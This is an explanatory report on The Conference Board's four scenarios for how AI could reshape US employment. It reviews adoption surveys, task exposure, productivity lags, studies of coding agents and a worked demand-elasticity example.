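# The Conference Board's Four Scenarios for AI and the US Labor Market

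## What the report is and the ideas needed to read it

In September 2026 The Conference Board, a US business membership organization and think tank, published a report on how artificial intelligence (AI) could change employment in the United States. It describes four scenarios rather than making a single prediction. Each scenario is a possible future for employers, schools and governments to prepare for.

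The worry behind the report, that technology will take people's jobs, is old. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) trace it through steam power, electricity and computers in *Workforce in motion*, a study from the consulting firm McKinsey. They think it has become urgent again because AI affects cognitive work, which once seemed hard to automate. Software can now summarize a contract, answer a customer's complaint or write a computer program, so legal assistants and programmers have reason to worry about their jobs, as weavers and typists once did.

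The journalist Steve Randall (2026), in *What AI means for jobs*, an article for the trade publication InvestmentNews, gives each scenario a single line:

- Gradual augmentation: AI "primarily helps workers rather than replacing them".
- Concentrated gains: "a limited subset of industries and roles" captures most of the productivity benefits.
- Uneven disruption: certain occupations suffer significant job loss while others grow.
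- Massive displacement: jobs disappear "on a scale rivaling the most severe economic shocks in US history".

Randall does not give a probability, end date or number of jobs for any of the four scenarios. The scenarios cover only the United States, and the figures Randall reports cover only US firms, workers and metropolitan areas.

The scenarios, as defined, can overlap. Gains could be concentrated in a few industries in the same year that certain occupations shrink, which would be both concentrated gains and uneven disruption. Equitable Growth similarly writes in *Navigating the research on AI's impact on work* (2026) that AI could reduce wages for some workers while raising them for others. It lists who shares in the productivity gains and how suddenly the changes will come among its open questions. The Conference Board's four scenarios are, roughly, different answers to those two questions.

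### The publisher and its members

The Conference Board announced the report on 15 September 2026 in a press release, *AI Could Reshape the US Workforce in 4 Very Different Ways*. Randall's article, published the next day, is the source here for the wording of the scenarios and the report's figures. Randall writes for financial advisers, and the article's comments on what the findings mean for their clients are Randall's, not the Conference Board's. The Conference Board held a public webcast on 17 September, *Preparing America's Workforce for the AI Era*, about what employers, colleges and policymakers could do.

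David K. Young, who spoke for the report in Randall's article and also appeared on the webcast, is president of The CEO Center, the Conference Board's public policy arm. The center was formerly called the Committee for Economic Development (CED), as The Conference Board (2026) confirmed in a release of 26 August that dates its founding to 1942. The new name was at most a few months old at that point, because a release of 20 January, The Conference Board's *CED Outlines 2026 Policy Priorities Ahead of Nation’s 250th Anniversary* (2026), still used the old one. Young also led the organization under its old name, and is listed as President of CED in The Conference Board's *CED Announces Recipients of Its 2026 Distinguished Leadership Awards*.

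The committee has a long record in Washington. The Conference Board says its committee's early work led to the Marshall Plan, the American program that helped rebuild Europe after the Second World War, and to the Bretton Woods Agreement, which created the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

The center's members are chief executives, other senior executives of leading US companies, and university presidents. The Conference Board says they represent more than 30 industries, over five million employees and more than $2 trillion in annual revenue. When the center used the CED name, The Conference Board said that the trustees, who were chief executives and board directors, guided the center's research.

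Employers back this report about what may happen to employees. This is an advantage because they will decide whether to buy AI tools, whom to hire and whom to let go, and they know things about those decisions that outside economists have to infer. They also have a stake in the answer, because a company keeps at least part of the money it saves when it needs fewer staff, while much of the cost of a lost job falls on the worker and on public programs. The webcast panel had two speakers from the CEO Center and others from Toyota, IBM and Elon University, but none from a union.

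None of this shows that the findings favor employers. An organization that wanted only to reassure the public would be unlikely to include massive displacement among its scenarios. If the membership influenced the report, it probably had more effect on the advice to leaders, which involves deciding who should pay for retraining and lost income.

The evidence Randall reports comes largely from existing research by others, including experiments with customer support staff, writers, software developers and management consultants. The Conference Board added its own 2024 AI and Automation Risk Index and a projection about office work. The result looks like a review of existing research with scenarios based on it. Randall mentions no economic model that generates the four futures. The Conference Board had covered the same ground in its 2024 brief *Future-Proofing the Workforce for the AI Era*.

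The Conference Board did gather new data for a separate study, published in November 2026, for which it surveyed 775 leaders internationally and held 35 interviews (Mitchell, 2026, *Only 11% of firms have fully planned for AI impact*). Eleven percent of companies had fully included AI in their workforce planning, and another 35 percent had done so for some functions, roles, units or locations. A further 34 percent were discussing AI but had not put it into any plan, and 13 percent were not yet assessing it. These last two groups, nearly half of the companies, had not included AI in their staffing or financial plans. The September scenarios are for leaders in that position, though the survey was not limited to the United States.

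### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a number and a date, that people can eventually check. *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*, published by HRD, reports a forecast from a survey of economists. The median respondent expected the US labor force participation rate, the share of adults who work or look for work, to fall from 62.6 percent to 61 percent by 2030 and to 58.3 percent by 2050. In 2030, anyone will be able to compare the 61 percent forecast with the official rate.

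A scenario describes a possible future in enough detail that people can ask what they would do in it. Presenting one does not imply that it will happen, or that it is more likely than the others. A scenario can include dates and numbers without being a forecast. For example, the World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) sets its own four scenarios in 2030, and *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calculates unemployment for each of its scenarios.

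Young defends the use of scenarios by arguing that AI is advancing too fast for leaders to wait until its effects on the labor market are visible. Young says the task is "to prepare for each possibility". This argument has considerable merit. The evidence on jobs is thin and recent, so a figure such as "20 percent chance of massive displacement" would look more exact than the evidence behind it, and readers would remember the figure but forget how uncertain it was.

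Preparation costs money, and how much to spend depends on the odds of each scenario. Suppose a law firm can retrain its staff for $1 million, and the training would save it $10 million if uneven disruption arrived and nothing otherwise. The training pays for itself on average if the chance of uneven disruption is above one in ten. A firm that has four scenarios and no odds must estimate that chance itself, or act as though it had. Scenarios without odds are also hard to prove wrong. These four range from mild help to historic job loss, so almost any outcome will resemble one of them, and the resemblance would be weak evidence of forecasting skill.

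Without probabilities for the scenarios, policymakers can still favor measures that would make sense in all of them. A Carnegie Endowment paper on the AI jobs debate takes this approach, looking for policies, such as better data collection, that would be useful whichever camp's predictions prove right. This works for cheap, flexible measures, but expensive ones, such as income support on the scale needed in a depression, still require a judgment about how likely they are to be needed.

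The Conference Board's one forecast in the report is that, within three years, 60 to 70 percent of jobs in the cognitive workforce will involve collaboration between people and AI, and 15 to 25 percent will involve only human work. The cognitive workforce means people whose jobs center on knowledge and information rather than manual labor. The remaining 5 to 25 percent of jobs would presumably be work that AI does more or less alone.

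Readers can't use this projection to tell which scenario is coming, because it covers shares of jobs, and a share can stay the same while the total number of jobs rises or collapses. For example, a company with 100 analysts would match the forecast if 65 of them worked alongside AI, and it would still match if it cut the department to 20 and 13 of them worked that way.

### From tasks to jobs: the example of a paralegal

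Most disagreements about AI and employment turn on a handful of terms that are easy to run together. One occupation is enough to separate them. A paralegal assists lawyers with the preparation of cases, and the job is a bundle of tasks. Imagine ten: summarizing documents, searching for precedents, checking citations, drafting routine filings, indexing evidence, keeping the case calendar, interviewing witnesses, talking with clients, taking exhibits to court and helping at trial. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

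Task exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could perform or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. If AI could help with six of a paralegal's ten tasks, the paralegal's exposure is 60 percent. The figure depends on whether one counts tasks or hours. If those six tasks take 30 hours of a 40-hour week, exposure measured by time is 75 percent.

Researchers estimate exposure in much this way across hundreds of occupations. They often start from the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a US government database that lists what people in each occupation do. BCG's *AI will reshape more jobs than it replaces* (2026) combined O*NET with a list of 1,500 job roles and judged each task against a set of criteria, including that the task needs no significant physical presence. A paralegal's citation check would meet that criterion, but the trip to court would not. The Conference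 Board's index also uses O*NET data. In 2024 it rated about 48 percent of tasks in science, technology, engineering and mathematics as highly exposed, compared with 23 percent in manual trades and production.

Exposure figures are easy to misread. *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work* (Kinder, de Souza Briggs and colleagues, 2024) found that more than 30 percent of workers could see at least half of their occupation's tasks disrupted by generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. This figure measures what the technology could affect, not how many workers will lose their jobs. A law firm where nobody uses the software has the same exposure as one that uses it all day.

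Adoption is actual use. It begins when the firm buys a tool and the paralegals work with it, and many things can delay it, such as client confidentiality or a partner who distrusts the summaries. Ramírez and colleagues make the same distinction between what technology could automate and its deployment in real work, which determines how much of the potential an employer captures.

A firm that adopts AI can use it for augmentation or automation. Augmentation makes workers more productive in jobs they keep. For example, a paralegal might ask AI for a first draft of a filing, correct it and finish sooner. Automation performs a task in place of a worker, as when software checks every citation. The two often go together. A paralegal who no longer checks citations has more time for witnesses, so automating one task augments the worker. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science,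 found that AI can be used to improve workers' outcomes or to displace them. They warned that focusing only on displacement leaves out new kinds of work and systems that let people use their expertise on more tasks. Which use prevails depends partly on managers, including the members of the CEO Center.

Displacement means losing a job because the work no longer goes to a person. Automating tasks does not by itself cause displacement. Suppose a firm has ten paralegals who each work 40 hours a week, and AI cuts the time per case by a quarter. Cases that took 400 hours a week now take 300, the work of seven and a half paralegals. If the caseload stays the same, the firm can lay off two people. If the firm passes the savings on in lower fees and attracts a third more cases, it needs 400 hours again and keeps all ten. Exposure, adoption and the time saved per case are the same either way. Only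 demand for legal work differs, and exposure scores do not measure it.

The firm could instead keep everyone and move their hours to work that AI does badly. MIT Sloan, the business school, quotes a researcher who urges employers to do this and calls it "task reallocation". The firm could also avoid layoffs by not replacing the next two paralegals who leave. This would eliminate two jobs and hurt graduates looking for their first position, but it wouldn't appear in layoff counts.

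Reallocation, without the word "task" in front, is the movement of workers from shrinking occupations, firms or places to growing ones. A displaced paralegal might move easily into a compliance department, but nursing, which has more openings in many towns, requires a license and years of study. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that only about one in seven of the American workers who may have to change occupation could do so with little or no retraining, and that roughly 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential or certification. A country can therefore create more jobs than it loses and still have many displaced workers who can't move into the new ones.

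Each of the Conference Board's four scenarios could affect a law firm's ten paralegals differently. Under gradual augmentation, they all keep their jobs and handle more cases. Under concentrated gains, a large firm with good software might take clients from smaller rivals, and its owners and a few specialists would collect most of the profit. Under uneven disruption, the firm keeps six or seven paralegals, and the others look for work while hospitals and builders are hiring. Massive displacement begins with the same layoffs, but accountants, programmers and claims adjusters also lose their jobs at the same time, and the growing occupations cannot take them all.

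## How widely AI is used at work, and why its effects are hard to measure

At the end of 2025, about 18 percent of US firms and 41 percent of US workers reported using AI, according to Randall. Yet gains in productivity and changes in employment have been slow to appear. All four of the Conference Board's scenarios fit these facts, because wide use with little visible effect could mean that AI will only ever help modestly or that much larger effects are still to come.

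### Why 18 percent of firms can mean 41 percent of workers

Randall does not name the surveys behind these figures, but both figures match those in Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a note by a Federal Reserve staff member. The 18 percent comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which received about 20,000 responses from firms in each two-week round in late 2025. The 41 percent comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey that asks workers whether they use generative AI for their jobs. Bick, Blandin and Deming say in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025) that they have asked these questions quarterly since their first survey on generative AI in August 2024.

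Most of the gap comes from differences in firm size. The Census Bureau's figure counts each firm once, regardless of how many people it employs. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of US firms but employ about 27 percent of workers. The firms most likely to use AI are those with 250 or more employees, which employ 56 percent of workers but make up less than 1 percent of firms.

Measures of AI use at work can differ widely and all be correct, because some count firms and others count workers. A hypothetical town has 100 firms and 1,000 workers. Ninety of the firms are shops with four workers each, and ten are companies with 64 each. All ten companies and eight of the shops use AI. Those 18 firms are 18 percent of the total, but they employ 672 people, or 67 percent of workers. If 410 of the 672 use AI themselves, a survey of the town's workers will find that 41 percent use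 it.

A real counterpart to the town's 67 percent comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which surveyed about 1,000 executives in November 2025 and weighted their answers by number of employees. It found that 78 percent of the labor force worked at firms that used some form of AI, and 54 percent at firms that used large language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The 78 percent figure is broad because the question listed seven technologies, including robotics and autonomous vehicles. Allen treats it as an upper bound on the share of workers who have access to AI tools at work.

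Survey wording also affects measured adoption. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use "in any of its business functions". A furniture maker whose bookkeeper drafts emails with AI might say no to the old question and yes to the new one. Allen's growth figures imply that adoption under the old question was a little under 10 percent in September 2025. The Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (2026) put the share at 20 percent in early 2026 under the new question, double the share that used AI in core production at the end of 2025. Most of the apparent growth from the September figure to The Conference Board's 18 percent therefore comes from the change in the question.

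### The figures in 2026

Adoption has risen since then by both measures. In the Census Bureau's data, 20 percent of firms used AI in early 2026, about two percentage points more than at the end of 2025. In the Real-Time Population Survey, the share of workers using generative AI reached 45.2 percent in May (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*).

Estimates from other surveys of workers range from 28 to 55 percent, largely because the surveys define use differently. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reports Census Bureau data from August in which about 55 percent of workers said they used AI on the job, most often to search for information. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, describes a two-year study by Gallup and two nonprofit groups in which 28 percent used AI at least weekly and 54 percent had not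 used it at work. Daily use is much rarer, at 12 percent of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey of November 2025 and 8 percent in a mid-2025 Gallup survey, according to Allen.

| Who was counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any business function (Census Bureau) | December 2025 | 18% |
| Same | Early 2026 | 20% |
| Workers at firms that use AI (Atlanta Fed) | November 2025 | 78% |
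| Workers using generative AI for their job (Real-Time Population Survey) | November 2025 | 41% |
| Same | May 2026 | 45% |
| Workers using AI on the job (Census Bureau) | Reported August 2026 | about 55% |
| Employees using AI at least weekly (Gallup and two nonprofit groups) | Reported October 2026 | 28% |
| Workers using AI daily (Gallup) | Mid-2025 | 8% |

Definitions explain only some of the differences. The Real-Time Population Survey found 35 percent of workers using generative AI at least weekly in November 2025, well above the 28 percent that Chalfant reports almost a year later. The Real-Time survey is conducted online and covers only adults aged 18 to 64, and people who answer online surveys may be keener on new software than most. The two-year study may also include older answers. Together, these surveys suggest that around half of American workers have used AI for work and that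 roughly one in ten was using it every day in 2025.

Hours give a better idea of how much work involves AI. In May 2026, generative AI accounted for 6.3 percent of all work hours and saved time equal to 2.2 percent of them, according to Nordqvist. Averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI, that is about two and a half hours of use and 53 minutes saved in a 40-hour week. If users work the same hours as nonusers, the average user spends about five and a half hours a week using AI and saves just under two.

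### "Widespread but shallow"

The most detailed evidence on what workers do with AI comes from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), who added questions to the Real-Time Population Survey in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Nobody can answer questions about thousands of tasks, so the researchers asked for each person's occupation and then showed them the ten most important tasks for it in O*NET. Respondents marked the tasks they regularly did, and then the ones for which they used generative AI. These answers give an adoption rate for each task, which is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it.

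Adoption was highest in management and professional occupations, especially in business, finance and computing, and for tasks such as data analysis and writing. It was lowest in personal services and for manual tasks or tasks that involve dealing directly with people or equipment. Some of that work involves care or safety, and fear of liability may keep AI out of it.

Bick and colleagues call current adoption "widespread but shallow". Workers use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half of the workers use it. In a law firm with ten paralegals, for example, four might check citations with AI while the other six do it by hand. Surveys of employers show a similar pattern. Human Progress' *Regional businesses are adopting AI without widespread layoffs* presents a regional survey in which more than 60 percent of service firms used AI,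 up from 40 percent in 2025, but usually only a small share of each firm's workers used it. In a Conference Board survey covered in TechIntelPro's *AI impact on workplace remains muted despite high experimentation*, 60 percent of organizations were at an early stage, mainly experimenting, and 11 percent had integrated AI more deeply.

Shallow adoption makes it harder to tell what AI does to jobs, because many studies rely on exposure scores and do not observe who uses AI. Bick and colleagues compared several scores with actual use and found that they explained between 5 and 53 percent of the variation across occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers tend to use AI less than their scores would suggest, perhaps because of privacy rules or modest technical skills. People with a lot of freedom in how they work tend to use it more. The researchers did not test The Conference Board's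 AI and Automation Risk Index, but it also measures exposure using O*NET data, so it probably has similar limitations.

Some researchers instead use records of conversations with chatbots. These show real use but can misclassify the task, because the software that sorts the conversations has only the text and not the user's occupation. A lawyer who asks ChatGPT to tighten a brief is drafting a legal document, but the software files the request under editing. More than 15 percent of conversations in OpenAI's data fall under the task of editing written materials, while only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with records from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and found that the correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They conclude that estimates of occupational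 exposure based on such records, which several studies of AI and employment use, are probably inaccurate.

AI's effects are also hard to measure because workers choose whether to use it. If the paralegals who use AI were already the quickest in their office, comparing them with the others will exaggerate what the software does. Experiments that give AI to only some workers avoid this problem, and several have found sizable gains. But each covers a narrow set of tasks, so they can't show what happens to a whole economy when half its workers use AI a few hours a week.

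The *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) from SCSP, a technology policy group in Washington, warns that data for tracking AI's effects in real time do not yet exist at the necessary scale or quality.

### The Solow Paradox

In 1987, the Nobel laureate Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Companies had spent heavily on computers, but productivity, or output per hour of work, was still growing slowly. The gains arrived "some two decades later," according to Randall, and The Conference Board suggests that AI may follow a similar path.

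One reason for such delays is that a new tool saves little until people reorganize the work around it. If AI drafts a court filing in ten minutes but the partner who must approve it reads filings only on Fridays, the case moves no faster. To benefit, the firm has to change who checks what and when. It may also have to change how it charges, since billing by the hour brings in less when the work takes fewer hours. The economic historian Paul David made this argument about electricity in 1990. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

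Training causes delay too, because people who are learning a system are not producing much with it.

The third reason is that official statistics miss much of the investment firms make in using AI. When a firm buys a machine, national accounts count it as investment, and so as part of the economy's output. When its staff spend months rewriting procedures and cleaning up files so that AI can use them, that work also has value for years, but the accounts mostly leave it out. Suppose a firm's staff work 1,000 hours and produce $100,000 of services, or $100 an hour. During the changeover they spend 100 of those hours on new procedures, so they produce only $90,000, and measured productivity falls 10 percent, to $90 an hour. Afterward they produce $110,000 in the same 1,000 hours, and measured productivity rises 22 percent. If statisticians had counted the new procedures as $10,000 of investment,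 measured productivity would have stayed level during the changeover and then risen 10 percent. Economists call the dip and recovery a productivity J-curve.

The Conference Board's *A Framework for Agentic AI and Work Redesign*, published in August 2026, argues that workforce readiness limits productivity more than the technology does. Agents, AI systems that carry out a goal over several steps, need people to oversee them and handle exceptions, which uses up some of the time they save. In the cases the organization modeled, only a third to a half of the gains claimed for AI held up under the checks a careful finance chief would make. The research drew on interviews, focus groups and workshops with human resources and AI leaders, who may be inclined to see organizational problems as the main obstacle. The National Academies reach a compatible conclusion, that AI can raise labor productivity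 over time but the lags, barriers and costs can be significant.

In a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 US workers that Fortune (2026) described in February, people reported higher productivity when they used up to three AI tools and much lower productivity when they used four or more.

Even a real gain might still be too small to detect in the productivity statistics. If the time savings of 2.2 percent all turned into extra output, output per hour would be a little over 2 percent higher than without AI. That is about 0.6 percentage points a year over the three and a half years from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to May 2026. US productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next for unrelated reasons. The true contribution is probably smaller, because the savings are workers' own estimates and some of the saved time will go into longer breaks or more careful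 work. The absence of a clear jump in the statistics is therefore weak evidence that AI does nothing, but better evidence that it has not yet transformed the average workplace.

### Whether AI will be faster than the computer

How long computers took to raise productivity depends on when one starts counting. US productivity growth picked up in about 1995, only eight years after Solow's remark, and slowed again about a decade later. The delay was "two decades" only if one counts from the mid-1970s, when the first personal computers went on sale. Counting two decades from ChatGPT's release would put AI's gains in the early 2040s, while counting eight years from when economists noticed the AI puzzle would put them in the mid-2030s. One historical case isn't enough to show which count is right, and neither date is a strong basis for a company's plans.

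The Conference Board expects that the transition to AI could be faster and more disruptive than the transition to computers because AI reaches into cognitive work. Greater disruption is a reasonable expectation, since AI can do parts of jobs that earlier software could only assist with. The argument for a faster transition is less convincing. The number of tasks AI can do affects the eventual size of the change, but a firm with more tasks to reorganize may well take longer to do so.

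A better argument for speed is that AI needs little new equipment. A worker today can open a chatbot on the computer already on the desk, while an office in 1985 had to buy computers first. Nordqvist notes that research behind the Real-Time Population Survey found that generative AI spread faster at work than the personal computer did after its mass-market launch. But this shortens only the first stage of the delay. Companies still have to retrain people and redesign their work, and shallow adoption suggests that most have barely begun.

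AI might speed up those later stages as well. The Conference Board says in its August framework that redesigning work on a large scale requires AI, for example to break jobs down into tasks. A computer in 1987 could not study a company's procedures and suggest better ones. But the framework also says that firms must keep revising how they divide work between people and AI as the technology improves, so a redesign finished this year may be out of date by next year. On balance, the transition to AI will probably be quicker than the transition to computers, though the speed of adoption so far is a poor guide to how much quicker.

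Jobs could also change before productivity does, because an employer who expects AI to take over a task next year can stop hiring for it today. Companies that wait to see AI's effects in productivity statistics may find that the labor market has already changed.

### The projection for cognitive jobs

The Conference Board projects that within three years 60 to 70 percent of cognitive jobs will combine people and AI, while 15 to 25 percent will remain human-only, which implies a fast transition. Randall credits the figures to The Conference Board but names no survey, model or earlier study behind them. Without a stated method, readers can only compare the figures with what is already known.

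The answer depends on what "collaboration" means, which Randall's article does not define. If any use of AI at work counts, the projection looks cautious, because some industries have already reached the projected level. In November 2025, 62 percent of workers in professional services, 63 percent in finance and 70 percent in the information industry used generative AI for their jobs, according to Allen. Those industries also employ people who do little cognitive work, such as cleaners and security guards, so the share among their cognitive workers is probably higher. Use across all US workers, including manual workers, rose by 4.5 percentage points in the six months to May 2026. At that pace, it would pass 70 percent by the middle of 2029.

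If collaboration means that AI takes part in most of a person's work, the projection is bold. Generative AI accounted for about 6 percent of work hours in May, and in most occupations the majority of workers did not use it for a given task. Reaching that level in most cognitive jobs within three years would require the kind of reorganization that took far longer with computers.

Other forecasts are of similar size but measure different things. CBS News reported in *AI will affect more than half of all U.S. jobs* that BCG researchers expect AI to "reshape" 50 to 55 percent of US jobs over the next three years. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that more than 70 percent of workers could need some reinvention of their work, because new tasks may take up more than 15 percent of their time. The Conference Board's projection would be more useful if it included a threshold like that 15 percent, which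 someone could later check.

Randall does not say what happens to the remaining 5 to 25 percent of cognitive jobs. The Conference Board's August framework supports the guess that AI would do this work alone, because it advises leaders to divide work among AI alone, people working with AI, and people alone. This is still an inference, since the framework's executive summary gives no percentages for the three groups, and the framework classifies work while the projection classifies jobs.

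If the inference is right, the remainder matters more for employment than the headline figure, because it consists of jobs that AI does without a worker. Some of that work might be new, such as answering customers overnight when nobody did before. But if most of it is work that people do today, the low end of the range would mean losing one in twenty cognitive jobs within three years, and the high end one in four.

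## Gradual augmentation: AI mainly helps workers

In gradual augmentation, the mildest of the four scenarios, AI mostly helps workers, so most people keep their jobs and get more done. Four conditions must hold for this to describe the whole labor market. AI must raise each worker's output. People must remain necessary for part of each job, or employers could replace them with software. Customers must want enough of the extra output to keep everyone busy. And the change must be slow enough for workers to learn new tasks and for firms to shrink departments through retirements instead of layoffs.

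The first condition has much stronger evidence than the other three. But a job that AI improves can still disappear, and workers seem aware of this. TechIntelPro's *Workers Optimistic on AI Improving Jobs* (2025) reports on a Conference Board survey in which 85 percent of workers expected AI to improve their jobs within two years and 42 percent expected it to reduce employment at their organization, so at least a quarter must have expected both.

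### The early experiments

Randall cites early studies of productivity in four kinds of work. In customer support, a 2023 analysis by the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that AI raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 14 percent. Noy and Zhang's experiment on professional writing found that AI made people more productive and more satisfied with their work, and that the weakest writers gained the most.

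The 26 percent figure for software developers comes from *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025). Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company each gave a randomly chosen group of developers an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Across the three experiments, which covered 4,867 developers, those with the assistant completed 26 percent more tasks than those without it. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the experiments are good evidence that the assistant helped, but the data are compatible with an increase of anywhere from about 6 to 46 percent.

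In the consultants' study, AI helped management consultants work faster and better on tasks that the model could handle. But on tasks beyond its ability, consultants with AI were 19 percent less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it. This is probably because a chatbot's wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones, and consultants who have just seen it do well on similar work have little reason to check. Researchers call the boundary of what a model can do a "jagged frontier" because it does not match people's sense of which tasks are hard.

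A newer experiment suggests that the problem persists beyond the 2023 models. Klier (2026), in *Faster, Higher, Stronger?*, gave three tasks to 128 knowledge workers at a multinational industrial company, some with generative AI and some without. The tasks involved knowledge acquisition (roughly, finding things out), packaging (presenting them) and creation (coming up with something new). AI made people faster at all three. It improved the quality of the packaging and creation tasks but reduced the quality of the acquisition task, where the results also became more uneven. This is awkward for employers, who can see the time savings immediately but may not notice the errors until later.

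### Why beginners gained most

In the support, writing and software studies, the least experienced or weakest workers benefited most. The usual explanation is that the AI supplied what they lacked. For example, software that suggests questions for identifying a billing fault helps a new support agent a great deal, but hardly helps a veteran who already knows what to ask. Klier also found that the gap between weaker and stronger workers narrowed on the two tasks where AI improved quality.

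AI helps newcomers, who need help most, but they may not be learning anything. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues randomly chose some of 573 consultants to receive ChatGPT and training in using it for data science problems outside their expertise. ChatGPT could not solve the problems alone. The consultants who had it scored higher than the control group on all three tasks, though not as high as expert data scientists. When they later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, they did no better than the control group.

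A worker in that position is more useful but also easier to replace, because anyone else with the same software can do much of the same work. Experts could lose too, because employers have less reason to pay for expertise if a beginner with AI can produce work close to an expert's. Equitable Growth lists this among the effects researchers anticipate, along with the more hopeful one that people will be able to enter occupations that used to be closed to them.

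Other research contradicts the finding that beginners gain most. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* covered more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 programmers. It found that less experienced programmers used AI most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones. The results probably differ because the task in an experiment is already defined, so a beginner with a good suggestion can finish it. In a real project, somebody has to decide what to build and notice when the AI's code is subtly wrong, and experience helps with both. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* adds that skilled people may also be more likely to adopt AI, so a tool that narrows gaps among its users could still widen them across the economy.

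This early work is now mostly outdated as a measure of what AI can do. The assistant in the software experiments completed lines of code, while today's coding agents take a description of a task, edit many files, run the program and return a result. Developers have told an MIT professor quoted by MIT Sloan that agents do "in a matter of minutes what used to take an entire day".

### What coding agents changed

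If AI is going to help workers on a large scale, the effect should appear first in software development, because developers have had the best tools for the longest time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. Productivity was measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues check before merging it into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

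The company hit its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain.

It is harder to say how much of the doubling was due to AI. He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, and compared that change with the output of coworkers in the same months whose AI use had not changed. They estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026. It might reflect better models and automated code checks, or have nothing to do with AI, so the full effect is somewhere between 1.5 and 2.09 times.

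Developers' output rose by only about 12 percent when they first used AI, then grew further with use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, although some people may have used AI heavily because they were already getting a lot done. Junior engineers gained no more than senior ones. Output rose by 44 percent in newer parts of the company's code but only by about 12 percent in parts from before 2022. This difference may help explain why, in an earlier field study, experienced programmers working on mature open-source projects were 19 percent slower with AI.

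This company is close to a best case. It put no limit on spending on AI tools, and its monthly bill for one of them rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Its success also created a queue for code review, because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) looked for the same kind of queue across more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where much of the world's software is written. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI without the researchers knowing. They then measured output at successive stages, from lines of code to finished releases. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that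 work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

| Stage of work | Output after adoption, as a multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful output, and AI tends to write a lot of them, but the increase still shrinks at every later stage. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. For example, a hypothetical feature might take 100 hours, 40 to write the code and 60 to decide what it should do, review it, test it and release it. If AI cuts the writing to 10 hours, the feature takes 70 hours and the team can finish 43 percent more features in the same time. Even if AI writes the code instantly, the feature still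 takes 60 hours, so the team can finish at most 67 percent more.

The release figure is also limited because it comes only from developers who had already published releases before adopting the tool, a minority of the sample. Still, Chen and Stratton (2026) found a similar pattern using a different method and different data. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that adopting coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. It found no statistically significant increase in finished work, and its estimates rule out an increase larger than 12 percent. Reviews took longer, and more of the code needed revision.

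The first condition for gradual augmentation therefore holds in software, but more weakly than one would expect from the headline figures. The same bottlenecks support the second condition, because a firm that wants more software needs people to review and decide as long as those tasks take human time.

### From productivity to jobs

Higher output per worker can increase or reduce employment, depending on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand. An elasticity of 1.5 means a 1 percent price cut raises the quantity sold by about 1.5 percent.

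Suppose AI raises output per worker by 25 percent. Each unit then takes 1/1.25, or 0.8, times as much labor as before. If labor is the only cost and firms pass on the whole saving, the price also falls to 0.8 of its old level. With an elasticity of *e*, sales change by a factor of 0.8^(−*e*). Employment is sales multiplied by labor per unit, so it changes by a factor of 0.8 × 0.8^(−*e*), or 0.8^(1−*e*).

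| Elasticity of demand | Change in sales | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% |
| 1 | +25% | 0% |
| 1.5 | +40% | +12% |

The law firm that kept all ten of its paralegals by attracting a third more cases was, in effect, facing an elasticity of 1.

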